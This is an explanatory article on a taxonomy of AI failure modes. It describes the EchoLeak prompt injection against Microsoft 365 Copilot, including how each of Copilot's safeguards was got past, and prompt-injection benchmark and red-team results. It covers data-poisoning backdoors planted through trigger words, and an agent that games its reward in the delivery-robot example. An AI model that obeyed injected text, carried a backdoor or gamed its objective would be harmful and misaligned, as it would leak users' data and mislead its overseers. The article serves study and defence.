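# A taxonomy of AI failure modes: new attack surfaces, self-modification, gaming of the objective and unmodelled influences

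## What a failure mode is, and the four classes

A failure mode of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a distinct way the system can cause harm or fail to serve its purpose. The term comes from engineering. A steel bolt, for example, may shear under a sudden load or rust through over twenty years, and an inspector checks for the first with a load test and for the second with a torch. AI systems can fail in all the ways other software does, and also in some ways that ordinary software testing does not cover. These additional failures fall into four classes: attacks on the parts of a system that learn or read, changes a system makes to itself, high scores a system earns without doing the job, and influences its designers did not account for. The grouping dates from 2015 and 2016 and comes chiefly from Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who then directed Microsoft's research laboratory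 in Redmond.

### Models, agents and objectives

In an ordinary program, a programmer has written down what the machine should do at each step. Most AI systems of the 2020s are instead built around a model, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question or a photograph into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model rather than by hand. As *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers feed the model examples, an algorithm adjusts the numbers wherever the output is wrong, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

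A second stage shapes the model for use. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model intended for hospital use. In reinforcement learning, they give the model's outputs a score, called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect the preferences of people who compare answers, or come from a program that checks whether a piece of mathematics is correct.

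Developers train a large language model on large amounts of text, at first to predict the next word. On its own, the model takes in text and produces more text. Companies build products around such models, and Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A system is an agent if its software lets the model take a series of actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task with little human oversight. An agent that gets an address wrong can send a letter to the wrong place, whereas a chatbot would only show the user the wrong address.

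Training produces a program that works but that its developers cannot read. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace a fault to a line of code. Researchers often cannot trace how a model gets from a particular input to a particular output, because what it has learned is spread over billions or trillions of parameters. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests and on the score they use in training.

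That score is one form of objective, the quantity or test that a system has to satisfy. A user's instruction to an agent is another. A computer can rarely measure what developers want, so the objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in. In the plainest case, from Bengio and colleagues, a company wants a product that gives accurate and helpful information, and trains a model to predict the next word. The two aims only partly overlap. Similarly, a school inspectorate might want educated children and count examination passes. Passes do tend to go along with education, but the link weakens once someone starts to work on the passes alone.

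### Mechanism and damage

Suppose a hospital's appointment assistant sends a patient's records to a stranger. The stranger may have hidden an instruction in a form the assistant read, or the two may be patients who share a name and date of birth, a coincidence the tests didn't cover. The damage is the same, so a list of failures sorted by damage would put both under "breach of privacy", but the repairs are different. In the first case the hospital has to stop the assistant from obeying text in forms, and in the second it has to add another identity check.

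A failure mode is a mechanism, the sequence of steps that leads from a working system to a bad result. Sorting failures by damage instead gives an engineer little to work with, and it misses failures that have not yet hurt anyone, even though the same mechanism could cause harm later. Sorting by damage is still useful for other purposes. It helps a hospital decide whom to notify and how urgently, and it may be all an insurer needs.

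### The closed test and the open world

A chess program works in a closed world. It won't have seen most possible positions before it plays, but the rules fix which positions can occur and which moves an opponent can make. Many AI systems work in an open world, where nobody can list all the possible situations in advance.

However many combinations of known conditions a test covers, it can still miss a condition that nobody listed. Suppose engineers list twenty conditions that could be present or absent on a street, such as rain, darkness or a parked van. Together these make 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations. A simulator can run through all of them, and the engineers can then truthfully report that they have tested every situation on their list. If there is a twenty-first condition that nobody wrote down, the number of combinations doubles, and the half in which that condition is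 present goes untested without any sign of this in the results.

Horvitz (2016) made this point to a United States Senate subcommittee in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Systems developed in a laboratory or test facility later encounter situations that nobody modelled, including what he called "unknown unknowns", which he traced to gaps in what a system perceives and understands. He described methods, extended from control engineering, that can assure safe operation up to a tolerated probability of failure. Such mathematical proofs do not close the gaps, because the assurance holds only as long as the assumptions about the world do.

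Ten years later, there is experimental evidence of the same difficulty in language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers found that a simple rewording, such as putting the request into the past tense, could get round the refusal. The developers had evidently not anticipated this. Bengio and colleagues also report an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. This second result is more troubling for anyone who relies on testing, because the standard tests missed a change that had already happened. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, and when a model does so, its behaviour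 in the test is no longer a fair sample of its behaviour outside.

### From five risks to four classes

The grouping began as a longer and looser list in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. At the time, several prominent people, mostly from outside the field, were warning that superintelligent machines could threaten humanity. Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Horvitz thought that their colleagues should investigate any path to a loss of control, even an improbable and distant one, but that nearer risks needed more of their attention, and they listed five of these.

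The first class is programming errors. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that engineers have learned to test autopilot and spacecraft software to a high standard, but saw two added difficulties with AI: guaranteeing the behaviour of learned components, and keeping that behaviour sound in unforeseen situations. They suggested a second process that monitors the system, compares its behaviour with the designers' core intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm.

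The next class is cyberattacks. AI software is as vulnerable to viruses as any other software, and it also has new attack surfaces. An attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can influence a system. Someone who can alter the training data, or the preferences and trade-offs that designers have encoded, can change what the system does.

Dietterich and Horvitz called another risk the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", after the tale of the boy who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car might drive at 125 miles an hour whatever the danger to pedestrians and other drivers. They saw this as people failing to instruct the machine correctly, and pointed out that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the same problem. They proposed making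 the system partly responsible for avoiding it, by working out what people intend and stopping to ask when it is unsure.

The list also included shared control between people and machines as a separate risk. Airline accidents have resulted from misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots, because someone who has not been watching closely does not know the situation in detail when taking over. The last item was the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

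Economic effects do not belong in a taxonomy of failure modes, because they can follow from systems that work perfectly. Shared control can produce failures, but these are easier to understand as cases where the design leaves out the state of the human operator's attention. The list has no entry for systems that change themselves, although Dietterich and Horvitz did discuss a machine that designs ever more intelligent versions of itself. They thought such a runaway process ran counter to what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms, but allowed that self-design might still bring significant jumps in competence.

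Both men spoke the following summer at a workshop on safety and control for AI that Carnegie Mellon University held in Pittsburgh. Horvitz spoke in the opening session on 27 June and Dietterich the next day, according to the programme in the university's *Recorded Sessions* (2016). An attendee's notes on Horvitz's talk, which Microsoft lists as *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, give an idea of how his thinking had moved. He proposed searching for unknown unknowns by running several models side by side and examining the problems that any of them turned up. He also discussed reinforcement learning systems that short-circuit their own reward, raising the score without doing the work, and thought that a system able to analyse itself could guard against this. In the questions afterwards, the discussion turned to the trouble people cause because the trade-offs they claim to want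 often lead to results they dislike.

At the Senate hearing on 30 November 2016, Horvitz named three safety concerns. The first was that malevolent actors may attack one or more components of an AI system, and the second was that problems may arise from actions the system does not consider. The third was that people had expressed fears that smart systems might modify themselves and "shift their own operating parameters and machinery". He did not say that he shared these fears, but he said that concerns of these kinds should guide research. Elsewhere in the testimony, he described attacks that inject erroneous or biased examples into training data.

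Those three concerns leave out gaming the objective, although Horvitz cited two works that dealt with it. One was his article with Dietterich. The other was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sorted five accident problems by where each originates. Adding the Sorcerer's Apprentice back to the three concerns from the hearing gives the four classes.

### Four questions

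Each class has a question that identifies it. For attacks, the question is whether an adversary acted on the system. The adversary does not have to break in. In data poisoning, the adversary adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the adversary wants. In prompt injection, the adversary places text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. An adversary is someone who wants the system to go wrong, so a confused customer does not count, however bad the result. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing letters does not count either, because the system does what its user asks and the victim is someone else.

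Self-modification is a change a system makes to its own code, instructions, memory, parameters or objective that alters its later behaviour. For example, an agent modifies itself when it writes a note to a file and reads the file before its next task. Ordinary training does not count, though it changes every parameter, because the developers run it and can test the result. Many self-modifications are useful, but they matter for safety because a test applies only to the system as it was when tested.

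A system games its objective when it scores well on the proxy without doing what the proxy stands for. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. A system that misses its purpose and also scores badly doesn't count, because it is merely poor at its task and its developers can see that from the score.

The way the purpose is stated can decide which class a failure belongs to. The passengers in the car at 125 miles an hour reach the airport quickly. If their purpose was a fast journey, the car has served it, and the danger to pedestrians is a side effect, a change to the surroundings that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. If their purpose was a fast journey of the kind a sensible driver would make, the car has failed to serve it while fully meeting the objective. Dietterich and Horvitz favour the wider reading because they want a system to consider whether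 most people would judge its behaviour reasonable. The instruction alone gives no neutral way to choose between these readings.

An unmodelled influence is a factor acting on a system, or an effect of the system, that its designers' model leaves out. This class includes side effects of the kind just described. "Model" here means the designers' picture of the world as they have built it into the training data, the simulations, the tests and the objective. Horvitz placed the gap in the system's own understanding, but what a learning machine understands can differ from what its designers know. If engineers know that it snows but train the system only on pictures without snow, snow still counts as an unmodelled influence because they did not build it in.

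Almost any failure can be attributed to unmodelled influences, meaning factors outside the designers' model. Designers would have closed any attack route or loophole they had foreseen, so in a sense every failure involves something they left out, and this class could absorb the other three. The attribution is informative only if an investigator can name the missing factor and show that it explains part of the event that the other classes do not.

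### A delivery robot

A hypothetical robot delivers parcels along the pavements of a town. It uses a language model to read labels and signs, and it can add notes to its address book. Its operator trained it by reinforcement learning, with the number of deliveries per shift as the only reward. A sensor in the hatch records a delivery whenever the load gets lighter within ten metres of the right address.

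Suppose a delivery robot is trained to maximise the number of parcels it delivers per shift. Each delivery takes twelve minutes, including two to go up the garden path to the front door and back, so the robot makes forty deliveries in an eight-hour shift. If it skips the path and leaves parcels on the kerb, it makes forty-eight. Training favours the higher number, so the robot learns to leave parcels on the kerb, even in the rain. Its score rises by 20 per cent, and customers get wet parcels. This is gaming of the objective, because the robot scores well while missing the purpose of the task. No adversary acted on it, and it did not modify itself, since the operator ran the training. The scoring rule explains the whole failure, even if the designers also failed to think of kerbs.

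At six one morning, the robot finds no traffic at a crossing and notes in its address book that it doesn't need to wait there. At half past eight, it rolls out in front of a car. The designers had allowed for traffic and had instructed the robot to wait, but its note overrode that instruction. In this case, the answer is yes only to the question about self-modification.

An operator trained and tested the robot between April and October, and in January it slid off a frosty footbridge because neither the training nor the testing had included frost. A missing factor also explains why a dozen of these robots queue every morning on the one dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needs. Their objective has no term for blocking the kerb. They are not gaming the objective, because they deliver each parcel on time.

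Some failures belong to none of the four classes. For example, if a programmer has the robot read a distance in feet as metres, it will travel about three times too far, and an ordinary software test should find the error.

Suppose a thief tapes a notice to a garden gate, asking couriers to leave all parcels in the blue box round the corner. The robot's language model reads the notice, the robot leaves a parcel in the box, and the thief collects it. An adversary acted on the system, and if nothing else happens, the failure belongs to that class alone. If the robot also copies the new location into its address book, it has changed itself as well, and the next day it will go straight to the blue box even if the notice is gone.

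The second yes means that the repair involves more than taking down the notice, which ends the attack but leaves the false address in the book. The operator also has to correct the address so that the next parcel goes to the right place. Even then, another notice can put another false address in the book unless the operator restricts what the robot may write there.

It also changes who can get the evidence. Any passer-by can photograph a notice on a gate, but only the operator can compare the address book before and after. Real systems have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they used, what problems came up in development and how their models did on internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public. An outsider may see the damage from an incident clearly and still depend on the developer to explain how it happened.

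## Hidden instructions in an email: the 2025 Copilot flaw

The thief only had to put a notice where the robot would read it; he never touched the robot's software. Any system that learns from data or reads outside material gives attackers similar openings. Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, described the main ones to another Senate subcommittee in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2022).

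### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can tamper with what a system reads, poison its training data, alter components its developers took from elsewhere, or attack the finished model. Few developers build everything themselves. They download software, datasets and often whole models, so someone who alters one of these can reach every system that uses it. Horvitz noted that in 2021 a popular platform for building neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, had 201 ordinary security flaws. He also cited researchers at New York University who found that most of the AI frameworks in a popular repository did not check whether anyone had altered a model. Makers of conventional software had been running such checks for well over a decade.

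An attacker who sends a finished model many inputs and studies the outputs may learn enough to copy it, which Horvitz called model stealing, or may reconstruct private data from the training set, which he called model inversion. A hospital that trained a model on its patients' scans could have the model copied or its patients' private data exposed. Neither attack changes how the system behaves, so its users may notice nothing.

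The best-known early attacks on inputs used pictures. Researchers changed the pixels in a photograph of a panda so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and an image model labelled the result a gibbon. Others got a model to take a stop sign for a yield sign. The model computes its label from the pixel values, so an attacker who can study the model can work out which way to nudge each pixel to favour a wrong label. Each nudge is tiny, but a photograph has many thousands of pixels and the effects add up. Cruder changes can also work. Horvitz cited a study in which rotating a scan of a skin lesion led a model to classify it as malignant. Developers can include altered pictures in the training data, which makes a model harder to fool, but the possible alterations far outnumber those anyone can train on.

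An attacker may need only a sentence in plain English to manipulate a language model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score applicants' CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV asking for approval, and the model may follow it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the name "prompt injection" to 2022. Security researchers call the recruiter's case indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later read. They use "jailbreak" only for cases where the user tries to get a model past its own safeguards.

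### What Copilot read and what it could send

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites for relevant material. It puts the results and the question together in the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and the model writes an answer. The search provides most of the product's usefulness, because the public text used to train the model doesn't include a company's contracts.

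In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that a stranger could use this search to get data out of a company. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the team's own account. The stranger sends an employee an email that contains instructions. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and the software retrieves the email as relevant. Its text then enters the prompt along with the company's own material. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive information from the prompt, and writes it into the answer in a form that sends it outside the company.

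The leak could include anything in the model's prompt: earlier chat messages, documents the search had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It could not include files the employee had no permission to open.

Copilot could not send email by itself, and only employees could see its answers. Information could still leave when an application displayed an answer, because the application may automatically request outside content that the answer refers to, and the request can carry information to whoever receives it. Microsoft had put safeguards at several points along this path. One program screened incoming text for injected instructions, another removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved addresses limited where the application could send requests. The researchers found a gap in each safeguard. Their email read like ordinary office correspondence,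 the link filter did not recognise every kind of link, and a service on the approved list would pass requests on to other addresses.

"Zero-click" means that the employee does not have to click anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which would mean that the employee need not do anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) give a more detailed account in *EchoLeak*. They assume that the leak happens when Copilot answers a question, and that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally, which is likely with an office assistant. The employee would also have had little reason for suspicion, because the email could stop Copilot from citing it as a source.

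### The repair and the damage

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft soon after finding it. According to Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft then fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies made it public on 11 June 2025. Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a fix, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft has published little about what it changed. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from incoming material, and that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages from Copilot in some settings.

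GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, lists two severity scores on the standard ten-point scale. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), and analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality could be serious. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also judged that the attack reached beyond the faulty component and could slightly affect the integrity of data.

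There is no sign that any customer was harmed. Microsoft said so, Aim knew of no victims, and an entry that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added three days after the announcement lists no exploitation. But these statements do little to confirm one another, because Aim knew mainly about its own tests and Microsoft was by far the best placed to check what Copilot had done for everyone else. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real and widely used, but the only known thefts took place in Aim's own tests.

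Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on Ravia's article under the same title, saw the Copilot attack as an extended version of one that researchers had already demonstrated in about a dozen products. The new part was that the user did not have to click anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that soon followed in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email led the tool to look up private messages and send their contents to an outside address. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers and not from the user's computer, an employer monitoring its own machines could have missed it.

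### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a problem that looks much the same, called SQL injection after the language of database commands. When a visitor types a surname into a website, the site's program sends the database a command that includes the surname. If the program pastes the visitor's text directly into the command, the visitor can type something that the database will run as a further command. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database uses the separate text only to fill the blank, so it would treat even a valid command as a surname to look up.

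A language model has no such blank. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each next token from everything before it. Developers can put labels around the email to mark it as outside material, but the labels are just more tokens in the sequence. They can also train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both measures make the model less likely to follow the stranger's instructions, but neither gives the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

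A rule to ignore all instructions in documents would not solve the problem either, because people often want a model to follow some of them. An employee may ask an assistant to deal with the requests in a colleague's email, or to fill in a form according to the notes at the top. The model then has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write instructions that look like those.

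David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully cure prompt injection. He prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and wants companies to treat the risk as permanent. Gruss also blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, but he is somewhat more hopeful. He sees it as a design flaw that a new kind of model, or compulsory controls in the surrounding software, could correct. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose model that separates instructions from data as strictly as a database can, so for now David C's advice is the safer basis for planning. David C also warns against repeating the history of SQL injection, which dates from the 1990s and peaked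 around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition, run over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, that tested how often such attacks still succeed. Each scenario put an agent partway through a job, such as checking a user's mail for anything urgent, and let the participant write one piece of the outside material the agent would read. In most scenarios, the participant won only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user no hint of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

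These percentages could overstate or understate the risk. Dziemian and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker seldom would. But each rate is per attempt, and email costs little to send. At 0.5 per cent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 tries if attempts were independent. The attempts in the study were not really independent. Against Opus 4.5, participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios and none in the other 24, despite some 12,000 attempts in all. A company can't learn from an average which of these groups its own product resembles.

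Other tests from 2026 give very different figures:

- *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) covers attacks on models that draft compliance documents. They succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 per cent against the older GPT-4o, and 89.7 per cent against a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The type of attack mattered as well. Attempts to extract data from Sonnet 5 worked only 2 per cent of the time, so other kinds of attack must account for most of its average.
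- *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, puts the average at 19.6 per cent when a language model judges the outcome and 15.4 per cent when a fixed rule does. The attacks also got in the way of ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini's score for completing the user's task fell from 77.5 to 62.6 per cent when the material contained an injection.

The newest models do much better against known attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks carried over from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, doubted that this meant the problem was solved. Fixed attack texts had already stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, but that autumn another team let a language model rewrite its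 attack after each failure, and success rates against twelve published defences rose from almost nothing to over 90 per cent.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore built a stronger attacker. Teams of AI agents search for a text that will make the attack succeed, post notes on a shared board and compare their best attempts. The target is an agent with tools from two unrelated fields, for example tutoring and health records. Its user asks it to book a tutoring session, and the attack succeeds only if the agent also makes a particular entry in the health records, with the details almost exactly right. The teams' attacks succeeded reliably even against models that had looked robust, and every target became easier to attack as the attacking model became more capable.

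The researchers switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models, so the test leaves out some protection that users of a real product would have. Kurakin and colleagues also deliberately chose harmless actions, which a model might perform even if it would refuse to delete a mailbox. They wanted to find out whether a model keeps to its user's instructions or merely recognises danger. They also point out that harmless steps can add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Their result does not measure the risk to any particular product, but it suggests that a low score against existing attacks is weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones.

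### Limiting what a successful attack can do

David C advises designers to assume that some injections will get through and to limit the damage with ordinary software, whose behaviour does not depend on a model's judgement. According to Willison, a system can leak data if it combines access to private information, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. EchoLeak needed all three, so removing any one would have stopped it.

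David C quotes a rule from a social media exchange: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could, so it could not compare the stranger's invoice with the company's contract, which is the kind of task people buy an assistant for. The Record notes that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

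Designers can separate untrusted text from internal documents by labelling it or by keeping it out of the prompt that holds them. Labels are easy to add and make attacks harder, but an attack can still get past them. Keeping outside material out of the prompt is a much stronger defence, but the assistant may then miss a relevant message because it came from outside the company. In more elaborate designs, the system fixes its course of action before the model reads anything untrusted, which makes it hard to handle tasks whose next step depends on what a document contains.

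An application can limit how data leaves by refusing to load outside content or contact unapproved addresses. Users lose some links and pictures, and the company has to maintain a list of approved addresses. EchoLeak also showed that the list fails if an attacker can send data out through a service on it. These restrictions do nothing against attacks that work without sending data out, such as an injected instruction to delete a user's messages.

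Filters that search incoming text for known attack phrases are easier to install than any of these, but an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C also recommends logging what agents do, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may appear in the logs before one succeeds. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he thinks a language model may be the wrong tool.

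### Microsoft's year of tests

Laboratory tests mostly examine models, but a company's red team, the staff who attack its systems before outsiders do, can examine whole products with their permissions, memories and safeguards. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, published in June 2026, draws on a year of such attacks on deployed agents and adds seven categories to the company's earlier list of failures. The red team found that injection through outside content was still the most reliable way in. In several tests, an attack went from an outside input to a serious result, such as stolen data, without anyone doing more than starting the agent, much as in EchoLeak. The testers bypassed human approval steps more consistently than they exploited any other weakness.

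The testers frequently used injection to plant instructions in an agent's memory, and one success was enough, because the agent recalled the instructions in later sessions. They also found it effective to introduce misleading material early in a long session, where no single step looked wrong. For many of the most damaging attacks, they first had to learn which tools the agent had and how its safeguards worked, which they could often do by asking the agent. Microsoft describes how common these weaknesses were only in words such as "high frequency", and does not give the number of systems or attempts. The findings therefore show what skilled attackers can do to real products, but not what share of products they could break into.

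The report gives more precise figures on outside software. OpenClaw, a free framework for building agents, appeared in January 2026, and users created more than 2,100 agents with it within 48 hours. A security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. In the first week, more than 1,800 installations were exposing passwords or access keys on the internet, and the marketplace for add-ons contained 336 malicious ones, some of which posed as trading bots to steal credentials. Software for the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools, accounted for 99 entries in the public catalogue of security flaws in 2025.

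Many of these are ordinary software flaws, but add-ons for agents can also be attacked through their descriptions. An agent learns what a tool does from a description in plain language, so an attacker who edits the description can change the agent's behaviour without altering any code. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss the edit. Microsoft advises companies to treat the descriptions as code by keeping to the version they have checked and watching for later changes.

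## Corrupted training data: the 250-document experiment

An attacker who gets malicious text into the training data changes the model itself and every product built on it, whereas a prompt injection works only while the text is in the prompt. Developers collect most of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic reported that 250 documents were enough to corrupt every model they tested.

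### Backdoors and the older assumption

Data poisoning can lower a model's overall quality or bias its opinions, for example towards one make of car. It can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase or a person's name. Suppose an attacker poisons a bank's model to approve any loan application that mentions a certain street. The bank could test the model on ten thousand applications and find nothing wrong if none of them mentioned the street, which only the attacker knows to try. Training can also make a model worse when nobody has corrupted the data.

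Researchers used to measure an attacker's power by the share of the training data the attacker could poison. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most earlier work on backdoors assumed a low share, such as 5 per cent or less. A 2024 experiment on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text, used 0.1 per cent. Measuring power this way sounds sensible, because clean documents ought to dilute poisoned ones. It was also reassuring, because developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to plant more documents with every new generation.

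### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing power. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations in total, and ran each combination three times to allow for chance.

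A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour largely because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other behaviours show up reliably only after fine-tuning. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put the trigger on a website to make a model unusable when it retrieves text from the site.

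The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each token. A model that gives equal probability to 50 possible next tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

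With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training. It was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 100 documents, the attack did not work at any size.

The larger models in that comparison also trained on more text, so their greater ability to learn could be hiding a real effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the text help separate the two. A 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents even when it had trained on four times as much clean text by then.

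The team found a similar pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the German backdoor through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

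### A constant number against a constant share

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the data would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length.

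| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data would take about six million documents. If the number needed stayed constant at that scale, an attacker would need only 250. Collecting more text would then not protect the developer, and could help the attacker, because a larger collection draws on more places where someone could plant a document.

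Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which works against dilution. The trigger probably matters too, because clean text almost never contains it, so more clean text gives the model few examples that contradict what it has learned. Poison meant to make a model worse in general lacks this protection, and its share of the training data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a share ε of corrupted tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ ≈ Cε<sup>a</sup>, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

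*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, testing a backdoor meant to make an agent use a tool covertly. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but many more were needed. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples, even where these made up 49 per cent of the data, and backdoors commonly took hold only from about 1,000. The required number is therefore constant only for a given behaviour and way of training. Even for GPT-3.5 Turbo's German backdoor, it rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters.

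Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 5,000 poisoned examples on their own never made a model answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. The model began answering in German once the researchers added clean examples, and did so more often as they added more. In a set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when 30 per cent of the examples were poisoned and vanished when all of them were. *SilentCall* offers part of an explanation. Without enough clean examples, a model tends to show the behaviour even when there is no trigger, so the backdoor is no longer hidden. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

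### From gibberish to a harmful command

An agent that runs an attacker's program could do more serious damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant this behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that write computer commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's address. The attacker could replace the program at any time without touching the model again.

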